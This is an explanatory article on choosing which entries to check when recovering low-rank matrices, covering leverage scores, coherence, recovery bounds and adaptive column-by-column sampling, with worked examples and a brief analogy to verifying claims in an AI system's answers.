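# Adaptive choice of which entries to verify in matrix completion, puzzles and AI oversight

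## What does it mean to recover a whole from a few checked entries?

Structured recovery is the problem of working out a complete object from a small number of its parts, using rules about how the parts fit together. Its best-developed branch, matrix completion, deals with tables of numbers in which most cells are missing. An *entry* is one cell of a table or puzzle grid, or one claim in a set of linked claims. A *check*, or query, is learning one entry's true value, possibly with error. Each check takes resources, such as a call to a survey respondent or an hour of an expert's time, so the checker has a *budget*, the number of checks he or she can make, and must choose which entries to check. A person who has time to verify only some of the linked claims in an AI system's answer faces a version of the same choice.

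### Rules narrow the possibilities and checks choose among them

Sudoku shows why checks are needed. Each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) gives the number of valid grids as 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960. A solver who had only the rules could fill in a valid grid but would have no reason to think it was the setter's. The *clues*, the cells that the setter reveals at the start, single out that grid. A newspaper puzzle usually has around 25 of them. If no clue shows a 3 or a 7, swapping every 3 with every 7 in one solution produces another. Both solutions obey the rules and match the clues, but checking one cell that holds a 3 or a 7 is enough to tell which is the setter's.

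Similarly, even a complete and error-free table of distances leaves infinitely many possible maps, because distances stay the same when the whole map shifts, turns or flips over. This matters to engineers who scatter sensors across a field, since they can often measure how far each sensor is from its neighbours and want to work out where the sensors are. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) gives an example using the Swiss railway timetable. From travel times between Lausanne, Geneva, Zürich, Neuchâtel and Bern, a standard algorithm draws a map of the five cities that closely fits the real one, but only after somebody has rotated and scaled it.

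To choose among those maps, the checker needs *anchors*, entries whose true values the checker knows and from which other values follow. Here they are sensors with known positions. With one anchor the map can still rotate, and with two it can still flip over the line between them. A third anchor off that line fixes the map. *Distributed Localization of Wireless Sensor Network Using Communication Wheel* (2020) gives the general rule that a flat map needs three anchors, and that three are enough if the network is globally rigid, meaning that the measured distances fit only one shape.

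Fomin, Ramanujan and Saurabh (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion* that when no distances are given, every valid distance table of the right size is an acceptable completion. Testing a partly filled table for consistency may also take a lot of computation. The paper cites an older result by Saxe that deciding whether any arrangement of points fits such a table is NP-hard when each row has just two filled cells, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases.

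Checking an object against itself can expose a contradiction, but finding a mistake that fits with everything else requires true values from outside the object.

### Why some entries carry more information than others

The smallest useful table has two rows and two columns. Suppose a checker knows that one row is a multiple of the other. Write M12 for the entry in row 1 and column 2, and so on. The rule then amounts to M11 × M22 = M12 × M21, and three entries fix the fourth:

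M22 = M12 × M21 / M11

If M11 is 2, M12 is 6 and M21 is 3, then M22 has to be 9. But if M11 is 0, M12 is 0 and M21 is 5, the rule becomes 0 × M22 = 0 × 5, which holds whatever M22 is, so the last cell is still unknown after three checks. Checking M22 instead of M11 would have determined the whole table, provided M22 was not zero.

The position of the checks matters even when the table has no zeros. Király and Tomioka (2012), in *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, use a table with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12), in which every row is a multiple of the first. Checking the top row, the centre and the bottom-left corner is enough to recover the table, because the centre shows that the second row is twice the first and the corner shows that the third is four times the first. Checking the centre and the four corners is not enough,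 because the table with rows (1, 1, 3), (4, 4, 12) and (4, 4, 12) matches all five values and obeys the same rule. Three corners already imply the fourth, so one corner check adds no information, and the centre alone cannot show how the middle row and column relate to the others.

Király and Tomioka give a test for this. Each row and each column is drawn as a dot, and a line joins a row to a column if the entry where they meet has been checked. A table of this kind without zeros can be recovered if and only if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines.

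### Rank, leverage and coherence

The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of columns from which every column can be built by scaling and adding. The *column space* is the set of all such combinations of the columns, and the *row space* is the set of all such combinations of the rows. In Király and Tomioka's table every column is a multiple of (1, 2, 4) and every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the rank is one and each space is a line. A table with columns (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) has rank two, because the last column is the sum of the first two, which are not multiples of each other. Its column space is a plane.

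Low rank is a reasonable guess about many real tables. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, which gave the first guarantees of exact recovery, take as an example a survey with a row for each person and a column for each question. If a few underlying traits drive the answers, the table has low rank or nearly so. For the film ratings in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict customers' scores, Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, cite 5 to 20 hidden factors as the number typically needed. A table of squared distances between points on a flat map has rank at most four however many points there are, as Dokmanić and colleagues prove. (Candès and Recht put it at two, which is the dimension of the map.)

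A *leverage score* is a number for how much one row or column contributes to these patterns. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2013), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, define it for row i of a table with n rows and rank r as follows. Take the unit vector that has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Project it onto the column space, which means finding the nearest point to it there. Then

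leverage score of row i = (n / r) × (length of the projected vector)²

Columns get their scores from the row space in the same way. The factor n/r makes the average score 1. For the column pattern (1, 2, 4), the squared lengths are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and multiplying them by n/r = 3/1 gives row scores of about 0.14, 0.57 and 2.29. The row pattern (1, 2, 3) gives column scores of about 0.21, 0.86 and 1.93.

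A small row can have high leverage. The biggest row has the biggest score in this example only because the table has rank one. Take a four-by-four table of rank two with three rows of (100, 100, 100, 0) and a last row of (0, 0, 0, 1). The three large rows score 0.67 each, and the tiny last row scores 2, the highest possible. The large rows are identical, so a checker who skips one can reconstruct it from the others, but the last row can't be reconstructed from the rest. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, conclude more generally that when a row is unrelated to the others, one basically has to see all of it.

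*Coherence* is the largest leverage score. It ranges from 1, when every row or column counts equally, to n/r, when some pattern sits entirely in one row or column. For Király and Tomioka's table it is 2.29, and the maximum possible is 3.

Two rank-one tables, each with 100 rows and 100 columns, show the extremes. In the first, every cell holds a 5, all leverage scores are 1, and any full row plus any full column determines the table. The second has the same nonzero number in every cell of column 1 and zeros everywhere else, so column 1 has a leverage score of 100 and the other columns have 0. A checker who reads row 7 and column 40 of the second table learns only one entry of column 1, because working out the others means dividing zero by zero, as in the two-by-two case. Every cell of column 1 needs its own check, and checks scattered at random mostly land on zeros.

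*Incoherence* is the assumption that coherence is low for both rows and columns, so that the information spreads evenly. Candès and Recht relied on it together with a further condition on how the row and column patterns combine. The analysis by Chen and colleagues does not need that further condition. Király and Tomioka object that assumptions like incoherence are usually impossible to verify, because they concern cells that nobody has seen.

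### How few checks could ever be enough

Counting free parameters gives a floor. Take a matrix with n1 rows, n2 columns and rank r, and write out r independent columns in full, which takes r × n1 numbers. Each of the other n2 − r columns is a mixture of these, and r weights describe the mixture. The total is

r × n1 + r × (n2 − r) = (n1 + n2 − r) × r

Mathematicians call this the number of *degrees of freedom*. With fewer checks, a continuous range of other matrices of the same rank would match a typical matrix on every checked cell, so no method can work with fewer in general.

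A 1000 by 1000 table of rank 10 has (1000 + 1000 − 10) × 10 = 19,900 degrees of freedom, about 2 per cent of its million entries. At rank 100 the number is 190,000. At rank 1000 it is the full million, so recovering a table without low-rank structure requires checking every entry.

The minimum number of entries to check also depends on which rules the checker uses. A thousand sensors on a flat map have 499,500 pairwise distances. The formula of Dokmanić and colleagues gives 2,994 degrees of freedom for a symmetric table of this size with rank four and zeros on its diagonal, but 2,000 coordinates describe the sensors completely. A method that uses only the rank therefore needs more measurements than one that uses all of the geometry. Nobody has a comparable formula for Sudoku, and McGuire and colleagues needed an exhaustive computer search to show that no puzzle with fewer than 17 clues has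 exactly one solution.

Making the minimum number of checks does not guarantee success, as the five badly placed checks in the three-by-three table showed. Király and Tomioka prove that a typical matrix of rank r also needs at least r checks in every row and every column. They also prove that, for rank two or more, if a fixed set of checks leaves out even one cell, some matrix of at most that rank cannot be recovered from it. If the other columns use only r − 1 patterns, the column with the unchecked cell can supply the last pattern by itself, so that cell can take any value without pushing the rank above r. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the extreme case, a table of zeros with a single 1 somewhere. Its rank is one, yet in the worst case a checker must look at every cell. Useful guarantees therefore cover either almost all matrices or only those that satisfy a condition such as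 incoherence.

### Three ways of choosing, and one way of filling in

In *passive sampling*, the checker chooses all the entries before seeing any answer and without knowledge of the particular object, typically at random. In a *fixed design*, the checker also chooses every entry in advance but uses what they know about the structure. In *adaptive sampling*, the checker uses the answers so far to choose the next entry. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2018), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation*, describe these choices as sequential and "feedback-driven".

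The 100-by-100 table with nonzero values in only one column shows how passive, fixed and adaptive checking differ. A passive checker who places 199 checks at random can expect about two of them to fall in that column. Someone who knows beforehand that all the nonzero values are in column 1 can use a fixed design and read its 100 cells. This is fewer than the 199 degrees of freedom of a rank-one table because the other columns are already known to be zero. An adaptive checker who knows only that the rank is one can read a full row, find the one nonzero value, and then read the other 99 cells in its column. That takes 199 checks, which equals the parameter count of (100 + 100 − 1) × 1.

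Many researchers would also call the fixed design passive, since no answer influences a later check. Treating it as a separate category shows whether a saving came from prior knowledge or from feedback. Prior knowledge has limits. Chen and colleagues estimate that knowing every leverage score of an n-by-n matrix removes at most 2n degrees of freedom, or 2,000 of the 19,900 in the example above.

The standard method for filling in the unchecked cells, *nuclear norm minimisation*, finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that agree with the checked entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in it. This problem can be solved efficiently, whereas the more obvious approach, finding the table of lowest rank, is NP-hard. For a given table, the result depends entirely on which entries were checked.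 If all of them were zero, the method returns a table of zeros.

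## Why do random checks miss what matters?

Suppose a table has 1000 rows and 1000 columns, and every entry is 5 except for 50 entries in one column, of which 25 are 6 and 25 are 4. The table has rank two because it combines two patterns, a column of fives repeated across the table and the 50 deviations. A checker who knows none of this might use *uniform sampling*, the most common form of passive sampling, which gives every entry the same chance of being checked.

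Suppose each entry has a 2 per cent chance of being checked, so the checker makes about 20,000 checks, or about five times the table's 3,996 degrees of freedom. The checker has a 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, chance of missing all 50 deviations. If that happens, every check returns a 5, and the checker fills in a table of fives. Otherwise the checker usually hits one or two deviations. These show that the column is unusual but do not help fill in the rest of it, because no other column contains the same deviations. To have an even chance of hitting all 50, the checker would have to check 98.6 per cent of the table.

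Uniform sampling checks about 20 entries in every column, including the unusual one. The other 999 columns are copies of each other, so most of their checks are redundant, but the unusual column can't be filled in from the others.

Ramazanli and Poczos (2020) show the same contrast with two small tables in *Optimal Adaptive Matrix Completion*. The first has one column of (1, 0, 0, 0) and five columns of (2, 2, 2, 2). The second has the columns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2, 2), (2, 3, 3, 3), (3, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 5, 5, 5). Both tables have rank two and the same column space, whose coherence is 2. A checker who skips the first column of the first table misses one of its two patterns, but any two columns of the second table are enough to find both. This difference shows up in the coherence of the row space, which is 3 for the first table, the highest possible value, and about 1.6 for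 the second.

Such columns occur in practice. Krishnamurthy and Singh give the examples of computer networks with a few anomalous machines and recommendation data with very popular items or very active users.

### What uniform sampling achieves when information is spread evenly

When a table is incoherent, uniform sampling works with a small fraction of the entries. A general guarantee for nuclear norm minimisation comes from Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, by the lead author of the work on leverage scores by Chen and colleagues. For an n-by-n table of rank r and coherence μ0, uniform sampling recovers every entry with high probability from a number of checks of the order of

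μ0 × n × r × log² n

where log is the natural logarithm. Earlier guarantees, which also needed the further condition on row and column patterns, grew with r² instead of r for some tables. Chen tested the difference on 900-by-900 tables made of blocks of ones along the diagonal. The share of entries needed rose in proportion to the rank, and recovery still worked at ranks well above 30, roughly where the earlier theory stopped.

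No method can do much better with uniform sampling. Candès and Tao proved a lower bound, which Chen states as a minimum chance of checking each entry:

½ × μ0 × r × log(2n) / n

Below this minimum, there is at least a one-in-four chance that infinitely many pairs of different tables within the same rank and coherence limits match on every checked entry. For a 1000-by-1000 table of rank 10 and coherence 2, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 per cent of entries, or about 76,000 checks, which is nearly four times the 19,900 degrees of freedom. The minimum rises with coherence and reaches the whole table at a coherence of about 26.

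The logarithm appears because random checks fall unevenly. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries*, compare this to collecting coupons, where the last few missing ones take a long time to appear. Reaching all n rows and all n columns takes about n log n random checks. In a table of rank 10, each row and column needs at least ten checks, as Király and Tomioka proved. With 19,900 random checks on the 1000-by-1000 table, each row and column gets about 20 on average, but around ten of the 2,000 rows and columns get fewer than ten.

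These guarantees describe how the number of checks grows with the size of the table, and their constants can be very large. Krishnamurthy and Singh quote a version by Recht with the constant written out. For a 1000-by-1000 table of rank 10 with the lowest possible coherence, it requires about 30 million checks, thirty times the number of entries. At that rank and coherence, it requires fewer checks than the full table has entries only when the number of rows, n, is above roughly 82,000. Simulations are much more encouraging. Panish and Villani found that recovery became essentially exact at a modest constant multiple of n × r × log² n checks, where r is the rank. They also report that passive methods break down when coherence is high, based on tests with synthetic tables of adjustable coherence.

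Uniform sampling can also recover the true values from noisy answers if those values come in fixed steps. Netflix film ratings are whole stars, for example, so an estimate that is off by less than half a star becomes exact after rounding. Tran and Vu use this to prove exact recovery from noisy uniform checks, assuming only low rank, incoherence and enough checks.

When the values do not come in steps, errors remain, and they are largest where checks are thin. Xi, Yu and Chen (2024), in *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling*, prove that the worst-case average error on an entry is at least a constant times

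noise level × √(r / k)

where k is the expected number of checks in the entry's row or in its column, whichever is smaller. Halving this minimum error therefore takes four times as many checks in the thinner of the two. Extra checks elsewhere in the table do not lower it.

### No passive plan avoids the problem

A passive checker can concentrate its checks in whole columns instead of scattering them evenly. In the table of fives, reading 500 randomly chosen columns in full gives a 50% chance of including the unusual one. That takes 500,000 checks instead of 986,000, but it is still half the table. Krishnamurthy and Singh proved that passive plans cannot do fundamentally better than this when the row space may be coherent.

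Their theorem concerns tables with d rows, n columns, rank r and a column space with coherence at most μ0. It places no limit on the coherence of the row space. The checker picks the best possible passive plan with m checks and the best possible method of filling in the rest, and then faces the table on which that combination does worst. The probability of getting at least one entry wrong is

failure probability ≥ 1/2 − ⌈m / (c × d)⌉ / (2 × (n − r)), where c = 1 − (r − 1) / (r × μ0)

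The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

For a table with d = n = 1000, r = 10 and μ0 = 2, c is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55, so c × d is 550, and n − r is 990. The failure probability after m checks is at least 1/2 − ⌈m/550⌉/1980. This bound stays at or above 1/4 as long as ⌈m/550⌉ is at most 495, which means up to 495 × 550 = 272,250 checks. A passive checker who sees less than about 27 per cent of the million entries will therefore fail at least a quarter of the time on some table of this kind.

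The proof uses a table with one hidden column. Nine of the table's ten patterns are in nine known columns, each with 50 nonzero entries in its own block of rows. The tenth is in one of 990 other columns, where it occupies 50 of the 550 rows that the first nine leave free. Each of those 50 entries may be positive or negative, and the rest of the table is zero. The checker may know all of this except the hidden column's position, which 50 rows it uses and the signs of its entries.

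If even one of the 50 entries goes unchecked, flipping its sign gives another table of the same rank and coherence that matches every answer. The checker can then only guess, and is right at most half the time. Reading part of a column is almost useless, because a random half of the 550 candidate entries would include all 50 with a probability below one in a quadrillion. The best passive plan is to read all 550 candidate entries in as many columns as the budget allows. With 272,250 checks, that covers 495 of the 990 columns. The hidden column is outside them half the time, and the checker guesses wrong in at least half of those cases, so it is wrong at least 1/4 of the time overall.

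The bound gets weaker when the column space is as incoherent as possible. At μ0 = 1, c falls to 0.1 and the same calculation gives 49,500 checks. For any fixed coherence above 1, though, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to d × (n − r), which is nearly the size of the whole table. *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (2016) sets this against the minimum when both spaces are incoherent, which is of the order of μ0 × n × r × log n. (If the column space may be fully coherent too, the table with a single 1 defeats adaptive checking as well.)

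The theorem covers uniform sampling, fixed lists of entries and plans that read whole columns. It leaves out one model, in which the checker decides independently whether to check each entry, with a separate probability for each, so the total number of checks varies. Krishnamurthy and Singh believe a similar bound holds for this model but do not prove it. The gap probably matters little for a checker who knows nothing about the particular table, because the total number of checks is nearly constant in a large table. For a checker who does know something, independent decisions with unequal probabilities are very effective.

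### Sampling by leverage score

Chen and colleagues showed that choosing the right probabilities removes the need for incoherence altogether. For an n-by-n table of rank r, the chance of checking the entry in row i and column j should be at least

C × (leverage score of row i + leverage score of column j) × r × log²(2n) / n

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. C is a constant that does not depend on the table. (The theorem also requires every entry to have some tiny chance, at least 1/n^10.) Nuclear norm minimisation then recovers the whole table with a probability of at least 1 − 5 × (2n)^−10.

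The total number of checks does not depend on coherence because leverage scores always average 1. The n row scores add up to n, and so do the n column scores. When the formula is summed over all n² entries, each row score appears n times and contributes to a total of n × n, and the column scores contribute another n × n. The scores therefore add up to 2n² for any table, and multiplying by the other factors gives an expected total of at most about

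2 × C × n × r × log²(2n)

In a coherent table, some rows and columns have very high leverage scores, balanced by low scores elsewhere. Uniform sampling can't take advantage of the low scores, because it has to check every entry with the probability that the highest-scoring row or column requires. The number of entries it checks therefore grows with the largest score instead of the average.

In the table of fives, the unusual column has a leverage score of 500 and every other column has about 0.5. The 50 rows with deviations score 10.5 each and the other rows score 0.5. Suppose the checker sets C so that an ordinary entry has a 2 per cent chance of being checked, as in the uniform sample. An entry in one of the 50 rows then has a 22 per cent chance, and the checker reads the unusual column in full. This takes about 31,000 checks, while uniform sampling needed 986,000 for an even chance of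 seeing every deviation.

Leverage sampling with known scores is a fixed design whose probabilities come from knowledge of the particular table. It therefore does not contradict Krishnamurthy and Singh's theorem, which is about passive plans that have to work for every table in a large family.

### Are these the right weights?

A table with ten blocks along its diagonal shows why the chance of checking an entry should follow the leverage scores. Each block has 100 rows and 100 columns and is filled with a single number, and the rest of the table is zero. All the leverage scores are 1. If every entry has the same 2 per cent chance of being checked, a given row has a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of getting no checks inside its block. The checker cannot recover that row's values, because they could be any multiple of the block's pattern.

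Suppose one block is only 10 columns wide. Its columns have leverage scores of 10, and each of its rows has 10 informative entries instead of 100. To keep the risk of missing a row the same, the checker has to check each entry in that block with about ten times the probability. Similarly, each column in a block with few rows has few informative entries, which is why the formula adds the row and column scores.

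Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about which plans can work. It assumes independent decisions about each entry and a condition called *location invariance*, under which identical rows must have identical chances of a check, and so must identical columns. For a wide range of possible scores, they construct a table of blocks on which any such plan fails if it gives some entry too low a chance. If the chance for any entry is below

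(row score + column score) × r × log(n/2) / (4n)

then with a probability of at least 1/n, infinitely many other tables match every checked entry and meet the same limits on rank and leverage. This minimum differs from the sufficient chance only by a constant and one logarithmic factor. Location invariance matters to the proof because it forces the whole block to share the low chance, which makes it likely that some row in the block has no checks at all.

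Chen and colleagues call location invariance a very mild assumption, and it does cover uniform sampling, leverage sampling and sampling by the size of entries. But it rules out some efficient plans. A table of identical entries, for example, needs only one full row and one full column, with no logarithmic factor. That plan breaks the assumption because it treats identical rows differently, reading one in full and a single entry from each of the others. The theorem therefore shows that leverage scores are close to the best weights for random sampling of individual entries, but not that every good plan has to use them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only some sampling plans and a limited range of scores.

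Checking large entries more often can still miss what matters, because a small entry can be important. Take the four-by-four table from the previous section, with three rows of (100, 100, 100, 0) and a last row of (0, 0, 0, 1). If the chance of a check is proportional to an entry's size, the 1 gets 1/901 of the total weight. If it is proportional to the square of the size, the 1 gets 1/90,001. With leverage scores, it gets 1/8.

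Sampling by size also never checks a zero, even though zeros carry information. If the last entry of the first row were 7 instead of 0, the table would still have rank two, and only a check on that entry would reveal the difference.

Chen and colleagues compared the plans on 500-by-500 tables of rank 5, varying how uneven the leverage scores were. They counted a plan as successful when at least 95 per cent of trials had a relative error of 0.01 or less. Sampling with the true leverage scores needed roughly 10 × n × log n checks, or about 31,000 of the 250,000 entries, however uneven the scores were. Uniform sampling and sampling by size did well on fairly even tables but needed many more checks as the tables became more uneven. The plans based on size had to estimate the sizes from a first round of uniform checks, so poor estimates may explain some of their worse results.

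The same theorem also helps when somebody else has already chosen the checks. Uneven patterns of checks are very common in real datasets, according to *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (2026). The checker can multiply each row and column by a weight before minimising the nuclear norm, then undo the multiplication. Good weights raise the rescaled table's leverage scores where the checks are dense. Chen and colleagues prove that for incoherent tables this can succeed where the ordinary method has no guarantee. The ordinary guarantee depends on the least-checked row and column, while the weighted version can use well-checked rows and columns to help fill in the others.

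### The weights depend on the unknown table

A checker needs the row space and column space of the full table to compute the leverage scores, but the checks are supposed to reveal those spaces. Krishnamurthy and Singh point out that nobody can calculate the right probabilities before making any checks.

A rough estimate of the table may not be good enough either. Wang and Singh (2015), in *Provably Correct Algorithms for Matrix Column Subset Selection with Selectively Sampled Data*, explain that two spaces can be close overall but have very different leverage scores. A small overall error can be concentrated in a single row or column, making its score badly wrong.

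A uniform 2 per cent sample of the table of fives contains only fives 36 per cent of the time. A checker who estimates the leverage scores from such a sample concludes that the table has rank one and that every row and column has a score of 1. The formula then gives every entry the same chance of being checked, so the next round is uniform sampling again.

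## How can a checker find the important rows and columns without knowing them beforehand?

The checker who sampled the table of fives evenly and saw only fives had no clue where to check next. A more reliable approach is to check a few entries in each column and compare them with the patterns found so far. If they fit, the checker can calculate the rest of the column. If they don't, the column contains something new and is worth reading in full. Krishnamurthy and Singh's algorithm does this one column at a time.

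### Testing one column at a time

The checker keeps a list of patterns, which is empty at the start, and picks m row positions at random. Then, for each column in turn, the checker does the following:

1. Check the entries at the m positions.
2. Find the combination of listed patterns that comes closest to those m values. This is the *least squares* step, because it makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible.
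3. If the match is perfect, use the same combination to fill in the rest of the column.
4. If any difference remains, read the whole column, add it to the list and pick m new positions at random.

In the following table, five columns are multiples of (1, 2, 1, 3), and column 4 is (1, 2, 0, 5).

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
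| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 15 |

Suppose m is 2 and every random draw picks rows 1 and 3. The list is empty at first, so the nonzero values in column 1 count as new, and the checker reads the whole column and adds (1, 2, 1, 3) to the list. In column 2, the checker sees 2 and 2, twice the pattern's values in those rows, so it fills in (2, 4, 2, 6). Column 3 works the same way.

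In column 4, the checker reads 1 and 0. The closest multiple of (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a sum of squared differences of 0.5. The checker therefore reads the whole column and adds (1, 2, 0, 5) to the list. Columns 5 and 6 fit the listed patterns, so the checker fills in their remaining entries. In total, the checker reads 16 of the 24 entries, four in each of two columns and two in each of the other four. That equals the table's degrees of freedom, (4 + 6 − 2) × 2.

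Now suppose the checker draws rows 1 and 2. The entries it sees in column 4 are 1 and 2, which match the first pattern. It fills in the column as (1, 2, 1, 3) and gets two entries wrong. The resulting table has rank one and agrees with all 14 checks, so the checker can't detect the mistake from the answers.

The test is *one-sided*, meaning that it can go wrong in only one direction. If a column really is a combination of the listed patterns, the same combination fits at any positions, so a checker who gets exact answers never reads a column in full unnecessarily. In a table of rank r, the checker reads at most r columns in full. The possible mistake is to miss a new pattern that looks like the old ones at the m positions. For a table with d rows and n columns, the total number of checks is at most

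d × r + n × m

In the table of fives, the probability that 90 random positions miss all 50 deviations is 0.95^90, or about 1 per cent. This method needs at most 1000 × 2 + 1000 × 90 = 92,000 checks, compared with 986,000 for uniform sampling.

The checker uses the same positions in every column until it finds a new pattern. Some choices of positions make two listed patterns look identical, and then the least squares step has no unique answer. In the table of fives, this happens if the checker has already listed the unusual column and its new positions miss all 50 deviations. If the checker drew new positions for every column, about 1 per cent of later columns would go wrong this way. Redrawing only after finding a new pattern limits the checker to r + 1 draws, however many columns the table has. Krishnamurthy and Singh point out that redrawing more often would make the number of checks per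 column grow with the logarithm of the table's size.

### Why each pattern must spread across many rows

Suppose column 4 were (1, 2, 1, 5) instead. It would differ from the first pattern only in row 4, so only a check in row 4 could reveal the difference. If a table had 1000 rows and a column like this, checking 90 random positions in that column would find the difference about 9 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of finding it, the checker would need to look at about half of every column.

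This is why the algorithm still needs an incoherent column space. A new column consists of a combination of old patterns plus a remainder, and the test detects only the remainder. The remainder also belongs to the column space. If that space has coherence at most μ0, no single entry can hold more than a share r × μ0 / d of the remainder's total squared size. The remainder therefore has at least

d / (r × μ0)

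nonzero entries. In the table of fives, d is 1000, r is 2 and the coherence of the column space is 10.5, so the formula gives at least 48 nonzero entries. The actual number is 50. A random check therefore hits the remainder with a probability of at least 1 / (r × μ0), and the number of positions has to grow in proportion to r × μ0.

The row space can have any level of coherence, because the checker tests every column. The algorithm finds the unusual column of fives as easily as a pattern shared by half the columns. If a table has an unusual row instead, the checker can work row by row, but has to know or guess that this is the better direction.

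### How many checks per column are enough?

Krishnamurthy and Singh's main theorem bounds the probability that the algorithm gets any entry wrong:

failure probability ≤ 10 × r² × exp(−√(m / (32 × r × μ0)))

Solving for m shows that the failure probability is at most δ if

m ≥ 32 × r × μ0 × log²(10 × r² / δ)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of rows or columns, so the number of checks per column can stay the same as the table grows. Under uniform sampling, that number has to grow with the logarithm of the table's size.

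The constants make the theorem useless for small tables. With rank 10, the lowest possible coherence and a failure probability of 0.1, m is about 27,000 checks per column, which is more than the number of entries in a column of a 1000-row table. In a table with a million rows and a million columns, the same m would cover 2.7 per cent of the entries. For the table of fives with 90 positions, the theorem bounds the failure probability at about 28, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A direct calculation puts the risk at about 2 per cent.

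*Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2013) proved an earlier version of the theorem, in which the number of checks grows faster with rank, as r^1.5 × log r instead of r × log² r. Its constants suit modest ranks better, though. It gives about 10,000 checks per column at rank 10, and the newer formula gives fewer checks only at ranks well above 100. *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling* later removed one of the newer formula's two logarithms. The total is then on the order of μ0 × r × n × log(r / δ), which matches a worst-case lower bound.

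Krishnamurthy and Singh simulated the method on square tables of rank 10 and varied their size. The chance of exact recovery depended on the number of checks per column and hardly at all on the size of the table, as the theorem predicts. On 500-by-500 tables, the share of entries needed grew in proportion to r × log r, which is slower than the theorem predicts, and in proportion to the coherence of the column space. They also built 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 with the most coherent row spaces possible. The column-by-column algorithm recovered these, but a standard nuclear norm method with uniform checks did not.

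Choosing m is the harder problem in practice, because the formula depends on the rank and the coherence, and the checker doesn't know either at the start. A checker who underestimates them may miss a pattern and see no sign of the mistake, as happened with rows 1 and 2 in the small table.

The perfect match in step 3 also requires a table of exactly low rank. If every column has small irregularities of its own, every column fails the test and the checker reads the whole table. Panish and Villani tried a version of the method on a 500-by-500 table with a highly coherent row space, and ignored differences below a set tolerance. Krishnamurthy and Singh propose a separate method for tables that are only roughly low-rank. It uses a few random checks to estimate the size of each column, then gives larger columns more checks in a second pass. The method aims for a close overall approximation, so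 overlooking a small column does little harm. In their simulations, it worked much better than uniform sampling when column sizes varied widely and about equally well when they did not.

Reading whole columns is natural in some settings. Krishnamurthy and Singh give the example of a network operator measuring the delay from one machine to all the others. In biology, a microarray measures the activity of all genes of interest at once, while slower tests measure single genes very reliably. In a film recommender, though, reading a column could mean asking one customer to rate every film.

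### Spending part of the budget on finding the important entries

Another approach returns to leverage scores and estimates them along the way. Chen and colleagues propose two rounds of checks. The checker spends a fixed share of the budget on uniform sampling and puts zeros in the unchecked cells. The table of rank r that best approximates this partly filled table supplies estimated leverage scores. The checker then spends the rest of the budget on random entries, giving each a probability proportional to

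estimated row score + estimated column score

Finally, nuclear norm minimisation fills in the table from the checks of both rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested this method and uniform sampling on the same 500-by-500 tables. They divided row i and column i by i^α to make the tables uneven. The rows and columns all matter about equally when α is 0, and the coherence is close to its maximum when α is 1. At 0.7, the scaling makes the last row about 78 times smaller than the first.

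With two thirds of its checks in the uniform round, the two-round method needed almost as few checks as sampling with the true leverage scores, as long as α was at most 0.7. It made roughly 21,000 uniform checks and 10,000 targeted ones. Two thirds was the best share for the uniform round, but anything between half and 80 per cent worked well. Even making 90 per cent of the checks uniformly was markedly better than making all of them that way. A very small uniform round did badly because the estimated scores were too far from the true ones.

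The method breaks down when the coherence is too high. If a few entries hold nearly all of a table's size, a uniform sample hits too few of them to show where they are, and the targeted round checks the wrong places. The experiments also don't test tables where an important column is no larger than its neighbours, like the unusual one in the table of fives. Such a column is much harder to find with this method. In the experiments, the scaling makes the large rows and columns the important ones, so a sample of the table's larger values already helps locate them.

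*MC^2* (Eftekhari, Wakin and Ward, 2016) proves a guarantee for a similar two-round method. The proof relies on the fact that finding the few highest leverage scores takes fewer checks than filling in the whole table. The estimates can be rough, and low scores need no estimate because the uniform round already provides enough checks for ordinary rows and columns.

Their version estimates the score of row i, in a table with n rows and n columns, as

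n × κ² × (squared size of the checked entries in row i) / (squared size of all checked entries)

where squared size means the sum of the squares. The *condition number* κ is the strength of the table's strongest pattern divided by that of its weakest, and the checker has to know it beforehand. When all patterns are equally strong, κ is 1 and a row's share of the table's squared size equals its share of the leverage. Otherwise a row that carries a weak pattern looks less important than it is, and the factor κ² compensates by raising every estimate. The theorem's conditions keep the largest estimated scores between a third of their true values and 3κ⁴ times those values.

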